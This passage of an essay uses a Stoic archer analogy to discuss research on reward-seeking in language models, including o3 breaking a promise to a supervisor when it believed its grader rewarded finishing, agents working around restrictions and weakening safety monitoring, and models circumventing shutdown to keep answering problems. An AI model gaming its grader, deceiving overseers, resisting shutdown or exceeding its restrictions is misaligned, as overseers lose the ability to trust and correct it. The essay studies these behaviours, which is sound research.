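### An archer who wants the judge's flag

Suppose a judge raises a flag for every good shot, and an archer cares only about the flag, not about hitting the target or aiming well. He shoots like anyone else if the judge sees well, but if the judge is short-sighted, he might pick his arrow up off the grass and push it into the target.

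There is now evidence that ordinary training can produce something like this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

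This is difficult to measure, because a model motivated to please its grader and one motivated to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore made the two goals conflict. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means necessary while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and later found that it could not finish the task without that tool.

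| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. On harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also followed the grader's preferences more as training went on. Their preferences among users, developers and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

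The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. For an open model that another group had trained to cheat, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning may not have this effect on every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the finding about o3.

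Pleasing the grader is also different from cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could rig a program to pass its tests but writes it properly because a grader would probably notice, thus acting acceptably for a bad reason. By contrast, a boat-racing program found an unintended way to score points without having any concept of a grader.

A model of this sort can be completely indifferent to results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, describes a case in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even ones. The model answers 4. Its indifference to what the user wanted made it worse, because indifference to results is safe only if the system values the right thing instead.

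The study leaves open whether the grader's approval is the model's end, in the Stoic sense. The definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. The difference would matter once the grader was gone, because a model that used approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep behaving well.

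### Why pleasing the grader might spread

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task and reasons about the grader in 20 of them. Of those 20 attempts, 14 succeed (70 per cent), while 40 of the other 80 succeed (50 per cent). If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its successes, the share that involve reasoning about the grader rises from 20 per cent to 14/54, or about 26 per cent, even though nobody rewarded that reasoning directly.

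The general rule is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average frequency equals the trait's covariance with success, divided by the average success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In a toy system, a trait that was not itself rewarded became more common when it was correlated with whatever earned reward, and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

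Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a broader framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from a toy model. The reasoning is that a trick that works on only one kind of task is reinforced a thousand times if the model practises that task a thousand times, but only once if the model practises a thousand kinds of task once each. In the second case, the habit of working out what the grader rewards is reinforced all thousand times.

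But doing careful work for its own sake is also a general habit, so by the same argument it should spread too. The two habits earn the same reward as long as the grader is accurate, but pleasing the grader earns more when the grader makes mistakes. So the argument explains why reward-seeking might win only when combined with flawed graders or some difference in how often models initially try each habit.

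Trainers cannot easily reward the right motive directly, because they see only behaviour. Anyone training an archer to value aiming well would have the same problem. In one technique, inoculation prompting, trainers tell a model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it cheats out of obedience and training reinforces obedience. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that the technique might instead reinforce the wish for reward, and that nobody can yet tell in advance which will happen.

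### Agents that don't stop

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. The same month, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and said this behavior might be a harmless kind of over-persistence.

These cases don't show what the agents valued. An agent that wants the result, one that wants a grader's approval and one that wants to have done everything in its power could all try to get around a locked door. Stoic reservation doesn't determine which obstacles an agent may go around, so an agent would also need something like Chrysippus' rule against pushing other runners.

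A model given unclear instructions can also seem attached to its task. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

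Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that such experiments are weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. They are also weak evidence that the models are attached to finishing their tasks, because a model told to finish a list, and not clearly told to stop, may carry on without caring whether it finishes.

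### Writing like Seneca

Making a model sound indifferent is much easier. *StoicLLM* describes two small language models that learned from up to 300 passages of Seneca and Epictetus and then answered 100 open-ended questions. Three larger models scored the answers on eight criteria, for a total between 8 and 40.

The better of the two models scored 27.79 when it was only told to be a Stoic philosopher and given no examples. Training it on 300 passages raised the score to 30.92, and putting a few examples in the prompt instead raised it to 32.24. Versions of this model often scored above 4.5 out of 5 for rational self-government and for Stoic vocabulary. No version of either model reached 2.20 for the duties people owe to one another.

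The low scores for social duty may mean that the models learned only part of Stoic doctrine, since they wrote well about composure but badly about other people. But none of the scores measures motive, because the models had no task they could fail, no restricted tool and no grader to deceive. Studying their motives would require the kind of test that Højmark and colleagues gave o3.

### Testing for effort without attachment

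A suitable test would give a system chances to get success, approval and a good attempt separately. Suppose a model is writing a program and receives three offers, each at a small cost:

| Offer | Model that values success | Model that values approval | Model that values a good attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A further check that improves the program but not its score | accepts | declines | accepts |
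| A change to the score that leaves the program broken | declines | accepts | declines |
| A repair after the deadline, through an account it may not use | accepts | accepts if the score would rise | declines |

A model that accepted only the further check, whatever it believed about its grader, would look much like the archer. Researchers could instil the beliefs through training, as in the o3 study, rather than through the prompt, so that the model is less likely to recognise the test and change its behaviour.

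This pattern would be good evidence against approval-seeking. It would be weaker evidence of indifference to success, because a model that badly wanted the program to work, but had a firm rule against using forbidden accounts, would make the same three choices. Lifting the rule wouldn't distinguish the two, because a Stoic doing everything in his power would also use the account once it was permitted.

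Researchers might therefore have to look inside the system. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found internal signals that track how easily the model could exploit its environment. When they suppressed the model's representation of its grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. One could try suppressing its representation of success to see whether careful work continues. But even a Stoic archer has to think about the mark to aim at it, so this would spoil the Stoic's aim as well as that of an archer who counts hitting the mark as good. The experiment would have to suppress the value that a system puts on success without changing its predictions, and it isn't clear that language models represent the two separately.

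### The price in diligence

Thorstad argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. The warehouse robot's abandoned recount is one example. MONA has a different drawback, which is that its agents earn less measured reward than ordinary ones almost by definition and are unlikely to find good strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A coach grading each move in advance would have given it a low mark. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, but recommend developing it for future ones whose plans people cannot evaluate.

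A MONA agent also learns less from failure than the Stoic merchant could learn from her lost voyage. MONA's overseer must not base approval on the actual results of the agent's action, because doing so brought the cheating back in the loan task. If the overseer wrongly expects an action to work, the agent can therefore fail repeatedly and still earn full approval, like an archer whose coach wrongly believes that bent arrows fly straight.

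Approval also doesn't reward care that the overseer can't see. An archer who wants to aim well or to hit the target has a reason to check the bowstring after the coach has gone home, but an archer who works only for the coach's marks doesn't.
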